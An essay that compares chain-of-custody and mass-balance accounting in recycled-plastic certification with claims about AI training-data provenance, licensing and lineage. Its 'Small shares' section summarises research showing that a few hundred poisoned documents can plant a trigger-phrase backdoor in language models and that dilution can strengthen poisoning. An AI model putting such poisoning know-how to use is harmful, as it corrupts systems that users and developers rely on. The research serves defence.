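# What recycled-material certification teaches about verifying AI training data provenance

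## How recycled materials are certified and how AI models are made

A provenance claim is a statement about where something came from and what went into it. Examples include a clothing label that reads "50% recycled polyester" and a developer's assurance that it trained a language model only on licensed text. In both cases, the seller knows something the buyer cannot see. Recycled polyester is the same polymer as virgin polyester, which is made from oil, and shirts made from either look and feel the same. Similarly, two language models can answer questions equally well even if one was trained only on the datasets its developer declared and the other was also trained on a few million undeclared books.

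Testing a finished product is of limited use for checking what it was made from. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1425* (2026), its rules for counting recycled plastic in drinks bottles, that nobody can yet reliably measure the recycled share of a bottle as it goes on sale. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the share earlier in the supply chain, each time the material's composition changes. Finding out what a finished AI model was trained on is no easier. The developer either releases the model as a file of numbers or lets customers use it over the internet, and neither comes with a list of the training documents. A model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data, but this reveals only that one document.

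The recycling trade certifies the path a material takes because it can certify little by inspecting the finished product.

### Six ways to keep track of a material

A chain of custody is the documented record of how a material moves and changes from its origin to the final product. Chains differ mainly in how much mixing they permit. The usual reference is *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions v2* (2025) by ISEAL, an association of organisations that run sustainability standards. *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, part of the UN Transparency Protocol (UNTP), a specification for digital supply-chain records, follows ISEAL's guidance and lists six chain-of-custody models.

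For example, a spinning mill might buy 100 tonnes of polyester fibre in bales. Certificates show that 40 tonnes came from old bottles. The other 60 tonnes are ordinary fibre with no certificate. For simplicity, we assume the mill wastes nothing.

| Model | What the mill does with the bales | What it may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Keeps the bales of one named recycler apart from all others, right through to the yarn | Wholly recycled yarn that a buyer can trace to that recycler |
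| Segregation | Combines certified bales from several recyclers, but never with uncertified ones | 40 tonnes of wholly recycled yarn, with no particular recycler attached |
| Controlled blending | Mixes certified and uncertified fibre in a fixed, known proportion, here 40 to 60 | 100 tonnes of yarn, all of it 40% recycled |
| Mass balance | Mixes the bales however it likes and keeps accounts | 40 tonnes as certified and 60 as ordinary yarn, whatever each spool contains |
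| Controlled mass balance | Does the same, but turns away any bale that fails a minimum requirement, such as proof of legal origin | The same as under mass balance, with the minimum holding for all 100 tonnes |
| Book and claim | Sells all its yarn as ordinary, and sells credits for 40 tonnes separately | 100 tonnes of ordinary yarn. Whoever buys the credits may make the claim, wherever their own fibre came from |

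The buyer of a particular spool knows how much recycled fibre is in it under segregation or controlled blending, but not under mass balance. CLEPA's *Mass balance model*, written for car-parts suppliers, reproduces the definition by ISO, the international standards body. The definition includes a note that the certified share may match the input only on average and will typically vary between outputs. One spool might be 70 per cent recycled and the next not recycled at all, and the mill still complies as long as it sells no more than 40 tonnes as certified. An attribution rule determines which outputs can carry the claim, and the choice of rule can change the claim a good deal.

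Critics treat mass balance as a loophole, but manufacturers seem to have no clear alternative in some processes. Chemical recycling breaks plastic waste into smaller molecules, which plants often combine with fossil raw materials before making new plastic. The proportions in the output are generally unknown, and the European Commission gives this as its reason for requiring mass balance there. Book and claim has a similar justification. The part of ISO's *Chain of custody* series that covers it mentions electricity grids and shared gas pipelines, where keeping the certified supply physically separate is impractical.

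Controlled mass balance is the newest model, and ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020) includes only the other five. ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025) explains that it was added because regulators and corporate reporting now cover all of a company's material, so even the uncertified part has to meet some minimum.

Each of the six chain-of-custody models applies to a particular claim rather than a whole factory, so one factory can use several at once. UNTP's example is a fabric maker that runs a separate line for organic cotton. Its organic claim uses segregation. But the bales on that line come from farms with different water use, so its water claim uses mass balance.

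The other caution, from ISO, is that a chain of custody cannot support a claim on its own, because it does not establish the conditions under which the material was produced. If the mill keeps 40 tonnes of polyester strictly separate but the polyester was never recycled, it is still virgin polyester.

### Who checks whom

A scheme owner is an organisation that writes a certification standard. Textile Exchange, a non-profit, owns the main textile standards, and ISCC owns one that chemical companies use. Certification bodies are companies that carry out routine inspections, auditing each site against the standard and issuing its certificate. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies.

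Checks become less frequent higher up the certification system. Certification bodies audit mills on site every year, with some exceptions. According to *Textile Exchange „Global Recycled Standard“-Zertifizierung* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), accreditation bodies review each certification body's records once a year. Every two years they also visit its head office and watch one of its auditors at work. Textile Exchange usually reviews each certification body at least once every three years.

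Certification produces two documents, which buyers can easily confuse. The site certificate, which Textile Exchange calls a scope certificate, confirms that a mill can produce and sell certified goods. It lasts a year under the Global Recycled Standard. The transaction certificate covers one particular sale and states how much certified material is in it. Textile Exchange's *Policy for Scope and Transaction Certificates* (2026) requires certification bodies to print on every site certificate that it is "no proof that any goods delivered by its holder" are certified.

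Three standards will come up repeatedly:

- The Global Recycled Standard (GRS) applies to products with at least 20 per cent recycled material and adds social, environmental and chemical rules. The inspection company Control Union wrote it in 2008, and Textile Exchange took it over in 2011. A product needs 50 per cent to carry the GRS label. The mill's 40 per cent blend could pass between companies as GRS-certified yarn, but a shirt made of nothing else could not carry the label.
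- Textile Exchange's *Recycled Claim Standard 2.0* (2017) (RCS) starts at 5 per cent and covers the recycled content alone, with no social or environmental criteria.
- ISCC PLUS covers waste, residues and plant-based raw materials, and accepts both mechanical and chemical recycling.

Both textile standards take their chain-of-custody rules from Textile Exchange's *Content Claim Standard 3.1* (2022), which relies on segregation and on blending that mills must document batch by batch. ISCC PLUS also certifies sites for mass balance. For example, INEOS (2026), a chemicals company, holds a one-year certificate, valid from April 2026, that lists mass balance as the chain-of-custody option for a polymerisation plant.

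The schemes also differ in who issues the document for each delivery. Under the textile standards, an outside certification body issues a transaction certificate. Under ISCC PLUS, the supplier writes its own "sustainability declaration" (Umweltbundesamt, *„ISCC PLUS“-Zertifizierung*, 2026), and auditors look at the records later.

Documentation is weakest at the start of the supply chain. Textile Exchange's *Global Recycled Standard* (2017) starts full certification with the recycler. Waste collectors and sorters only have to fill in declarations, hand over documents and accept visits. Every later certificate depends on the material having been waste, but that claim rests at first on the seller's word.

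Textile Exchange is replacing the GRS and the RCS with a single standard, the Materials Matter Standard. According to its *We are transitioning to the Materials Matter Standard and system*, the new standard takes effect on 31 December 2026 and becomes compulsory on 31 December 2027. The Content Claim Standard stays, so custody should work much the same way.

### Two kinds of cheating

Volume reconciliation is the basic check on all of these chains except book and claim. It tests whether the mill could have made the certified quantity it sold from the certified quantity it bought, after losses. Opening stock, plus what came in, minus what went out, adjusted for what production used and made, must equal closing stock.

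Suppose now that spinning wastes some fibre, and that the mill expects to lose 5 per cent. Its 40 certified tonnes should yield 38 tonnes of certified yarn, so it would have to explain a sale of 39. Under the Content Claim Standard, the mill must physically count its certified stock at least once a year and investigate if actual losses differ from expected losses by more than 5 per cent. The certification body also does its own reconciliation before issuing each transaction certificate, checking that the seller's account holds enough material and that the seller has not already used the same incoming certificates to cover other sales.

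UNTP distinguishes two kinds of fraud, only one of which can be detected from these sums. That one, volume inflation, is selling more material as certified than the certified inputs support. UNTP's example is a cotton mill that takes in 40 certified tonnes and then sells 60 tonnes of fabric as certified. The mill's own figures show the violation, whether it promised segregation or mass balance. The European Commission's bottle rules likewise forbid a company's balance of recycled material from going negative, because that would mean it had sold more than it made or bought.

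The other fraud is to add material that does not qualify and leave it out of the records. UNTP calls this contamination and substitution, but "undeclared input" is plainer and fits data as well as fibre. Suppose the mill buys its 40 certified tonnes, resells 15 of them without papers, and replaces them with cheap virgin polyester bought in cash. Its books show 40 tonnes of certified fibre in and 38 tonnes of certified yarn out, which matches the expected loss. Every reconciliation succeeds because the virgin fibre was never recorded.

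Detecting an undeclared input requires other evidence, such as laboratory tests of the yarn, or yields and production rates that look wrong for the machinery. Each kind of evidence has gaps. For example, a laboratory test can confirm that a fabric is 100 per cent cotton, as labelled, without showing whether the cotton is organic.

Ruling out volume inflation requires much less disclosure than ruling out undeclared inputs. For volume inflation, an auditor needs only the certified quantities in and out and an allowance for waste. To confirm that nothing undeclared entered, a buyer would need to see all the facility's inputs, outputs and processes, including stock levels and supply volumes, which companies almost always regard as trade secrets. As a compromise, UNTP proposes that an independent auditor inspect the books and report only the conclusion. It also asks both buyer and seller to sign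 for every transfer, because otherwise a facility could understate what it received and its accounts would still balance.

Auditing sites one at a time doesn't always reveal inflated claims. UNTP notes that if a thousand facilities each over-claim by two per cent, they can all pass their own audits. Only comparing the scheme's total with independent figures, such as national production or customs statistics, would expose the excess.

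### From raw text to a finished model

These rules were designed for physical goods such as bales and bottles. ISO's standard covers all materials and products but excludes services as final outputs, which would arguably leave out a model that customers can use only over the internet. Any parallel with AI is therefore an inference from how materials are certified, and it has to start from what AI developers actually do.

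A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It has adjustable values called weights, often many billions of them. The developer first collects text: copies of the public web (the non-profit Common Crawl publishes large ones), books, computer code, licensed news archives, sometimes users' conversations, and increasingly text written by other AI models.

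Programs then filter the pages, stripping out menus and advertisements, deleting duplicates and spam, and discarding pages that score badly on some measure of quality. A web page often leaves this stage as bare text, without its address or copyright notice, unless the developer chose to keep them. Even if a developer drops a newspaper's site at the publisher's request, it may still take in the same articles from a blog that reposted them. Filtering roughly corresponds to waste sorting in the recycling chain, the stage where the material is most varied and the records are poorest.

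The developer then mixes the sources in proportions it has chosen, perhaps going through an encyclopaedia several times and most web pages once. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, the model works through this mixture in small batches. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model gives a probability *p* to the one that really came next, and its error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. After each batch the software shifts the weights *θ* slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

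*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *L* is the average loss over the batch, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to each weight, and *η* is a small step size. Training consists of repeating that update, or something close to it, millions of times.

Each training batch adjusts many of a model's weights at once, later batches adjust the same weights again, and the updates don't record which document caused which change. Chemical recycling is a closer comparison than spinning, because its inputs also lose their form before anything new comes out. Spun fibres survive, and the yarn could in principle be pulled apart again.

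After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on much less data, chosen more carefully. This data may consist of example answers written by people, human ratings of the model's replies, or tasks that a program can grade automatically. Despite its small size, it strongly affects how the model behaves.

Many developers skip the first stages and build on another developer's model. They can download its weights and train them further, or merge several related models, for instance by averaging their weights. In a method called distillation, they instead train their own model on another model's answers to their questions. Model lineage is the record of which earlier models went into a new one by any of these routes. It matters for data claims because a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model can truthfully list every file it used and still leave out the data that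 the original developer used.

### What developers claim

Claims about AI provenance are mostly of these kinds:

- **Data.** The developer names its sources or describes them by type, or gives a date after which it collected nothing. It may also promise an absence, such as no customer conversations or no pages from site owners who opted out.
- **Licence.** The developer states the legal terms on which it holds the data: public domain, an open licence, a contract with a publisher.
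- **Lineage.** The developer states that it trained the model from scratch, or that it built on a particular parent, or that it did not train on a competitor's outputs.

A related kind of claim is about which camera or AI system produced a single image or recording, and who edited it afterwards.

In recycling terms, "we trained only on licensed data" is a segregation claim, and "a third of our data is licensed" is close to controlled blending. Segregation claims matter most in disputes over copyright and privacy, and they are also the hardest to support. A developer can show that it used Wikipedia by producing its copy. To show that it used nothing beyond its list, it would have to open all its data to inspection, as in UNTP's demanding case, and AI companies guard their data mixtures at least as closely as mills guard their suppliers. Volume inflation is a lesser worry here than undeclared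 data, which leaves no discrepancy in the records.

Recycled polyester changes hands several times on its way to a shop, and each sale leaves an invoice, a delivery note and records at a second company. Another difficulty with verifying AI training data is that one developer often collects, filters and mixes it, trains the model, and writes the provenance claim. No sale takes place when text moves from filtering to training, so no second company records what arrived.

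## What mass-balance accounting shows, and whether it carries over to training data

Suppose a chemical plant takes in 10 tonnes of oil from plastic waste and 90 tonnes of naphtha, a liquid that refineries produce from crude oil. The plant turns them into 50 tonnes of plastic, 30 tonnes of other chemicals and 20 tonnes of fuel. Real plants also lose some material, but this example ignores the loss. The process breaks both feedstocks into the same small molecules, so nobody can tell which plastic came from waste. The amount of plastic the plant may sell as recycled depends on which of three attribution rules applies.

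| Attribution rule | Recycled content in the 50 t of plastic | In the 30 t of other chemicals | In the 20 t of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 t | 3 t | 2 t |
| Fuel-use excluded | Up to 8 t | Whatever the plastic does not take | None (2 t drop out of the accounts) |
| Free | Up to 10 t | Whatever the plastic does not take | Whatever the plastic does not take |

Proportional attribution gives every output the same recycled share as the input, here 10 per cent. The fuel-use-excluded rule starts with the same split but doesn't count the 2 tonnes assigned to fuel. The plant may then reassign the 3 tonnes in the other chemicals to the plastic. Under free attribution, which ISO calls non-proportional, the plant can assign all 10 tonnes to whichever products have customers for recycled material. It might sell 10 tonnes of plastic as wholly recycled and 40 as ordinary.

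The plant buys the same feedstock and runs the same way under all three rules. Its books balance under each, because it never counts more than 10 tonnes of recycled content in its output. But the loosest rule lets it claim twice as much recycled plastic as the strictest.

ISO published a separate standard for mass balance in January 2026, which describes two methods. With a rolling average, the plant works out the recycled share of its inputs over a set period and applies that share to every output, so all 50 tonnes of plastic would count as 10 per cent recycled. With credits, each tonne of recycled input adds credits to an account, and the plant later assigns them to particular outputs, proportionally or not. A "requirements setter" picks the method, the attribution rule and the boundary within which the books must balance. The setter can be a regulator, a scheme owner or a company that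 takes part in the chain. ISO acknowledges that these differing choices may confuse people and damage the model's credibility.

ISO also distinguishes between item-based and market-based expectations. Buyers may expect that the item they bought has the property, or that their purchase supports more of the property in the market as a whole. In ISO's comparison of three custody models, controlled blending meets both expectations, while mass balance and book-and-claim meet only the market-based one.

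### Why producers want it and critics don't

Krueger, Krkljuš and Reuber (2026), who all work for the German chemicals company BASF, make the industry's case in *Chemical recycling*. Plastics producers depend on steam crackers, very large furnaces that break naphtha into many simpler chemicals at once. Mixing waste oil into an existing cracker lets a company start with small quantities and avoid the cost of a separate production line. The three assume that the oil costs 2.5 times as much as its fossil equivalent, and someone has to pay for it. Free attribution lets the company assign the whole recycled claim to customers who will pay extra, while proportional attribution spreads part of it over products whose buyers don't care.

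To sell one tonne of plastic as wholly recycled, our plant must buy 1 tonne of waste oil under free attribution, 1.25 tonnes under the fuel-use-excluded rule and 2 tonnes under proportional attribution. At the BASF team's price, those amounts cost as much as 2.5, 3.1 and 5 tonnes of naphtha. Krueger and colleagues' figures are further apart, with a cost multiple of 2.5 for free attribution and 15 for proportional attribution. They assume that only one product has a market for recycled content, and they call the case illustrative and extreme. I would trust the direction of their result more than its size.

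Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but, according to Plastics Engineering's *Recycled-Content Claims and the Mass Balance Debate*, dispute whether it can support a claim about a particular product. In *The Plastics Industry's Latest Deception*, a post for the Natural Resources Defense Council (an American environmental group), Singla gives the example of a cup labeled "30% recycled plastic" that may contain none. Under free attribution, a producer could also count waste that it burned to heat the process.

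Singla's objection does not extend to the rolling average, which corresponds to a real quantity of recycled material even if one item has more of it than the next. But the rolling average would be of little commercial use to chemical recyclers. Pyrolysis, the most common form of chemical recycling, heats plastic waste until it becomes oil, and Singla reports that this oil is too contaminated to make up more than about 10 per cent of a refinery's feed. An accurate average could therefore never rise much above 10 per cent, and a label with a higher figure needs credits. Fairtrade, which producers often cite as a precedent, uses the rolling average and requires the actual percentage in the claim. Certified cocoa also isn't burned to power the chocolate factory, whereas chemical recycling burns some of its material as fuel. Singla's post is out of date in saying that ISO permits only proportional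 allocation, since the 2026 standard defines both proportional and non-proportional allocation.

The sides also disagree about how much waste becomes plastic. *Plastic industry bookkeeping plans hide chemical recycling harms, critics say* (Asher, 2026) cites estimates of 0.1 to 6 per cent for pyrolysis, while Krueger and colleagues give 49 to 53 per cent for mixed plastic waste. These figures are so far apart that they can hardly be measuring the same thing. The share matters for the accounting as well as for the environment. The best defence of mass balance is that waste replaces fossil feedstock somewhere in the system, but if most of the waste ends up as fuel, a rule that credits it to plastic overstates even the total amount recycled into plastic.

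### The European rule for bottles

The European Union has chosen the middle rule for one product, drinks bottles made of PET, a polyester. Member states must meet a target of 25 per cent recycled plastic in these bottles, but until this year the method for counting it did not cover chemical recycling. Member states voted for new rules on 6 February 2026, as Argus reported in *EU passes SUPD implementation update* (2026). The European Commission adopted them on 30 June, and they came into force in July.

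The rules are stricter than the label "fuel-use excluded" suggests, because the operator has to use proportional shares until the waste oil reaches a steam cracker. If a refinery blends 10 tonnes of waste oil into 90 tonnes of crude and sends 30 tonnes of the result to a cracker, only about 3 tonnes count as recycled input. The other 7 are assigned to the refinery's fuels. The exact figure depends on how much of each ingredient boils at a temperature the cracker can accept. According to Argus' *Chemical recyclers mull EU mass balance progress* (2026), which described a draft with the same approach, this favours plants that upgrade waste oil separately and could hinder plans to run it through ordinary refineries.

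After the cracker, the plant may move recycled content between outputs, excluding fuel and losses. The Commission calls outputs that could become either fuel or plastic "dual-use". Suppose 10 of our plant's 30 tonnes of other chemicals are a dual-use gas carrying 1 tonne of recycled content. If the plant can prove that half the gas becomes materials, only half a tonne counts, and the ceiling for plastic drops from 8 tonnes to 7.5. Recycled content in solid dual-use outputs, such as char, does not count.

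The Commission added two chemical conditions. A feasible chemical route must exist from the waste to the product that carries the claim, and the claim must not exceed the share of the product that could have come from the waste. On a plain reading, if only two-thirds of a plastic's weight could come from waste oil, the plant's 8 tonnes would have to be spread over at least 12 tonnes of plastic, and no bottle could be labelled wholly recycled because of that oil. This brings back a weak form of the item-based expectation, since the plastic must be able to contain recycled molecules even if it does not.

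Accounts must also balance within three months, but a surplus may carry over. A company may not shift recycled content on paper from one site to another, although ISO permits this under certain conditions. An accredited verifier visits each chemical-recycling site every year, or every three years for smaller firms.

Plastics Europe's *Single-use plastic beverage bottles public consultation* (2025) welcomed the draft on behalf of plastics producers, but environmental groups opposed it. Zero Waste Europe's *Single-Use Plastic Directive ID* objects that companies could market products as recycled regardless of their true content, and that the dual-use category adds more flexibility. Rethink Plastic Alliance's *European Commission embraces problematic chemical recycling technologies* argues that firms could report more recycled plastic without changing anything. That is true only for plants that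 already use waste oil.

For now the rules apply only to PET bottles. Chemically recycled plastic from other OECD countries will count from 21 November 2027, unless the Commission finds those countries' waste management inadequate. The Commission must review the whole decision by 2030. Many in the industry expect the decision to become the template for packaging, a much larger category where recycled-content targets begin in 2030.

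### Why machine learning resembles a commodity

The best-known argument for applying any of this to AI, in Matus and Veale's *Certification Systems for Machine Learning* (2022), is based on what economists call credence properties, which buyers cannot judge even after using a product. Coffee drinkers, for example, can judge the taste but not whether the farm paid its workers fairly. Matus and Veale's examples for machine learning are how a developer collected its data and the carbon emissions from training a model, neither of which is visible in the model's answers.

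They point to a second similarity, in how the product is made. Machine learning, like many commodities, has a long production chain, with modular parts controlled by different parties, networks of labour, and inequalities between a rich core and a poorer periphery. A buyer at the end of such a chain sees only the last company in it.

Matus and Veale criticize a rival approach to certification. By their account, prominent efforts at the time ran through bodies such as the IEEE, an engineers' association best known for its networking standards. Those standards largely enforce themselves. If a laptop departs from the Wi-Fi standard, it cannot get online and customers notice at once, so its maker has every reason to comply. A model with undeclared training data works with other software as well as one whose data is fully declared, so its developer doesn't face the same pressure. Matus and Veale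 conclude that designers of AI certification should learn from sustainability schemes, which have always had to deal with sellers who could cheat without the product failing.

Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also drew on the sustainability sector in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It warned of a race to the bottom, in which cheap, unfounded certificates undermine trust in sound ones, and recommended that schemes be able to remove certification bodies that perform badly.

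I find the argument about incentives convincing. It shows that AI provenance needs outside checking and explains why a technical standard alone won't bring compliance. But the argument is about institutions, and sustainability schemes also rely on the technique of counting tonnes. That technique may not work for data, even though buyers in both cases can't see where the inputs came from.

### Custody models for training data

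The pairings below are inferences from the definitions of the custody models, and no standard makes them.

| Custody model | AI practice it resembles | What a customer learns about one particular model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Training only on one named archive | All its data came from that archive |
| Segregation | Training only on openly licensed and public-domain text from many sources | Nothing unlicensed went in, if the licences are genuine |
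| Controlled blending | Publishing a fixed recipe with the share of each source | How much of each source went in |
| Mass balance | Adding up licensed data across all the company's models and attributing it to some of them | Nothing definite |
| Controlled mass balance | The same, after removing one forbidden category from all the data | That the forbidden category is absent |
| Book and claim | Paying into a fund for authors, or buying credits, with no link to what any model learned from | Nothing |

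In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two Comma models on it, each with 7 billion weights. The models performed about as well as Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained with similar amounts of computing on largely unlicensed text. A developer can therefore make a segregation claim and still have a usable model, at least at that size. The weak point, as in recycling, is the first declaration. If a blogger reposts a newspaper article under an open licence, a collector who relies on the licence will file the article as open.

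AI training data is also blended. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reported that the training text was 60 per cent filtered web pages from Common Crawl, 22 per cent pages that people had linked to, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). But it described the books only as two internet-based collections, so readers could tell how much of the mix was books without knowing where the books came from.

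Mass balance is worth testing on training data because a company with many models and a few licences would have the most to gain from it. Suppose a developer trains ten models on a trillion tokens each. Publishers licensed a tenth of each model's tokens, and the developer took the rest from the web without asking. The ten models together used a trillion licensed tokens, exactly enough to cover one model. The developer calls Model A "fully licensed" and makes no claim about the other nine. This is free attribution, and the accounts balance just as the chemical plant's do.

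Model A was nonetheless trained on 900 billion unlicensed tokens, as was each of the other nine models. An author whose novel is in that data has the same complaint about all ten. Model A may reproduce passages from the novel even for a company that bought it to avoid copyright trouble. Similarly, if a bakery mixed one bag of gluten-free flour with nine ordinary bags and sold a tenth of the loaves as gluten-free, those loaves would still contain gluten.

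The plastic label is easier to defend because the benefit depends on the total. If 10 tonnes of waste oil really replace 10 tonnes of naphtha, the world extracts that much less crude oil, whichever customer gets the label. For the ten models, totals are not enough. If the developer had kept the licensed text apart and trained Model A on nothing else, the ten models together would still have used 1 trillion licensed tokens and 9 trillion unlicensed ones. An auditor who saw only the company's totals could not tell whether Model A was trained only on licensed text or was trained on the mixture and mislabelled, which is what its buyer needs to know.

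Consent works the same way. If a patient refuses to let her hospital records be used to train a diagnostic model, the agreement of nine other patients doesn't make up for it. Copyright, consent and safety claims are item-based in ISO's sense, and ISO rules out mass balance for expectations of that kind.

Some AI claims do concern the total, though. Of Matus and Veale's two examples of credence properties, the characteristics of data collection belong to the particular model, but carbon emissions from training add up across models. The effect of those emissions on the atmosphere doesn't depend on which model caused them, so a developer could reasonably average its emissions over everything it trained.

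Whether book and claim would suit payments to authors depends on the law. Some rights let owners refuse the use of their work, while others let anyone use it for a set price. If legislators allowed developers to train on published text in return for a levy, book and claim would work well. Each developer would pay for the total text it used, and a collecting society would distribute the money without tying any of it to one model. If the law required permission instead, the same payment would not show that the owners had agreed.

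### Small shares

Certification schemes allow small deviations, such as the 5 per cent margin around a mill's expected losses in the textile rules. This kind of tolerance is sensible when a small amount of contamination does only slight harm. For example, a shirt with 49 per cent recycled fibre is only slightly worse than one with 50 per cent.

A very small share of training data can change how a model behaves. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number hardly changed with size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text.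 The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish, so the result doesn't establish whether the same number would plant something more dangerous. But a rule that tolerated 1 per cent of undeclared text in a model trained on a trillion tokens would admit 10 billion tokens, over 20,000 times as many as those 250 documents contained.

Diluting poisoned data also doesn't always make it less harmful. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) reports that in small models, poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting data was added. A mill that adds clean fibre to a contaminated batch can be sure of reducing both the contaminated share and the problem it causes, but a developer who adds clean data can be sure only of reducing the share.

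So a percentage threshold suits a claim such as "at least 30 per cent of the text is licensed", where an error of a point or two is tolerable, but not a claim that no one has tampered with the data, because no percentage of tampered data is safe.

### What keeps the books honest

All the accounting above, including the versions that critics dislike, relies on the fact that matter doesn't multiply. A plant that buys 10 tonnes of waste oil cannot get 11 tonnes of recycled content out of it, and once it has sold a tonne of plastic it cannot sell that tonne again. The amount a company buys therefore limits how much it can honestly claim.

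Mass-balance accounting limits claims to the amount of certified material bought, but data can be copied without being used up. A developer can buy one licence for an archive of 50 billion tokens and train a hundred models on it, and all hundred can truthfully be described as "trained on the licensed archive". If a hundred spinning mills claimed the same 40 tonnes of certified fibre, an auditor would know that most of the claims were false. With the models, an auditor can't tell from the number of claims whether any of them is false.

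Contracts could restore some scarcity if publishers sold each licence for a single model and a registry numbered the licences. Two models with the same licence number would then be as suspicious as two shipments on one transaction certificate. This contractual limit would cap only claims to hold a licence, and would not help verify a claim that a model was trained on no other data.

Conservation of mass also helps detect undeclared inputs, though less reliably. If a mill adds undeclared polyester, either it produces more yarn than its books allow or some certified fibre has to leave unrecorded to make room. But a model's file size doesn't grow with the amount of training data. The two Comma models both have 7 billion weights, so their files are the same size, even though one was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

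### Counting the computing work

Computing is the nearest thing to a conserved quantity in training. A developer can copy a document for free but cannot train on it for free, since each token that passes through the model takes a certain amount of arithmetic. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of weights, and *T* is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. To get *T*, the developer multiplies the size of each source by the number of passes through it and adds up the results. The passes differ by source: OpenAI's GPT-3 saw its Wikipedia text two or three times but got through less than one full pass of Common Crawl.

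Suppose a developer declares 500 billion tokens, each used twice, for a model with 10 billion weights. Then *T* is 1 trillion and *C* is about 6 × 10²² operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 150 million chip-seconds, or about 42,000 chip-hours, which is under two days on a thousand chips. An auditor with reliable records from the data centre could compare this figure with the chip-hours actually used. If the chips had worked for 84,000 chip-hours, the developer would have to explain enough extra work to process another trillion tokens.

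That sets only a loose upper limit. Suppose an auditor can measure the work to within 5 per cent, which is optimistic because developers also use computing power for failed runs and experiments. The margin of error would then be 50 billion tokens. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the auditor could miss around 385,000 books, each used once in training. Fine-tuning on a further billion tokens would take one chip about 42 hours. Training on the 250 poisoned documents, roughly 420,000 tokens, would take the same chip about a minute.

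Better meters wouldn't detect substitution, which is the larger gap. If a developer says it trained on 500 billion declared tokens twice, it could instead have trained on them once and then on 500 billion undeclared tokens once. Both runs process a trillion tokens and use the same number of chip-hours, so computing records can't distinguish them. Volume reconciliation likewise can't detect a mill that resells certified bales and replaces them with virgin fibre. To catch substitution, an auditor would need protocols that check the training run itself and connect the work to particular data.

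Computing records are more useful for checking whether a developer used enough computation. A developer that claims to have trained this model from scratch must have used about 42,000 chip-hours. If the records show only 2,000, the developer probably started from someone else's weights. A dishonest developer could make up the difference by running chips on useless work, but it would have to pay for the other 40,000 chip-hours.

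### Totals from outside

The remaining check is to compare a whole scheme's claims with outside figures, which the Commission's bottle rules make possible. The declaration that accompanies imported material has to give the country of origin and the commodity code under which it entered the EU, so a member state could add up the declarations and compare the totals with its customs records. If importers declared more recycled plastic from a country than customs had recorded under those codes, some of the declarations would be false. Mismatches of this kind have exposed frauds. Customs records are good evidence because customs officers count goods for their own reasons, mainly tax.

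AI has a few possible counterparts, and each would help check a different claim. Publishers know who has bought their licences, so their records would be a good check on claims to hold one. If forty developers claimed to have licensed an archive that had only twelve customers, its owner could say so. Websites log crawler visits, so a news site could show that a developer's crawler had copied two million pages after the developer promised to stay away. The logs miss copies taken from elsewhere, such as a public web archive or a pirated library. Independent estimates of how much public-domain or openly licensed text exists would serve the same purpose as national production statistics. A developer that claimed to have trained on more distinct text of that kind than the estimate would show the same discrepancy as a country that exports more organic cotton than it grows.

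Electricity meters, cloud invoices and chip sales come closest to customs data, since power companies and chip makers keep these records for their own purposes. But the records measure computation, and a chip-hour spent on pirated novels looks the same on an invoice as one spent on Wikipedia. Undeclared text has no outside total to compare with, because copying a book doesn't reduce its owner's stock the way removing a bale reduces a warehouse's.

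## What studies of certification audits found

When there is no outside total to check a claim against, buyers depend on an auditor who visits the site and reads its books. For example, the spinning mill described earlier might want a certificate under the Global Recycled Standard (GRS).

### One audit, from application to renewal

The mill chooses and pays a certification body approved by Textile Exchange. Before the audit visit, the mill submits a set of standard documents. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the mill also needs written procedures, trained staff responsible for following them, and a yearly internal inspection. Under ISCC PLUS, the certification body first assesses the site's risks and bases the audit on that assessment.

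The auditor then goes to the mill, which must store certified bales apart from the others and be able to state at any time how much certified material it holds. The mill tracks each batch, including waste and returned goods, and records fibre made from used products, such as old bottles, separately from fibre made from factory offcuts. The audit also covers child labour, overtime pay, waste water and energy use, because the GRS has rules on all of these.

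Much of an ISCC PLUS audit is paperwork. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the company hands over weighbridge tickets, waybills, its suppliers' declarations and records of its opening and closing stocks. It must also declare its storage capacity, so an auditor should notice if the books show 500 tonnes in a tank built for 300. The company also has to explain how it calculated its recycled share and supply the underlying figures.

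A GRS audit can extend to the mill's suppliers. Recyclers must check every incoming load of waste and record what kind it is. Collectors and sorters earlier in the supply chain sign declarations, and auditors may inspect them.

After the visit, the auditor drafts a report. A colleague at the same certification body who took no part in the audit reviews it and may ask for more documents. If the colleague approves the report, the mill gets its certificate and must be audited again the following year. ISCC also checks every certificate itself, mainly to see that the required documents exist.

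The GRS has three grades of failure (critical, major and minor), each with its own deadline and consequences. The mill must fix every failure, even a minor one, before it can receive a certificate or end a suspension. ISCC PLUS allows 40 days for corrections. In serious cases the certification body suspends or withdraws the certificate, and if anyone suspects fraud, auditors can return unannounced.

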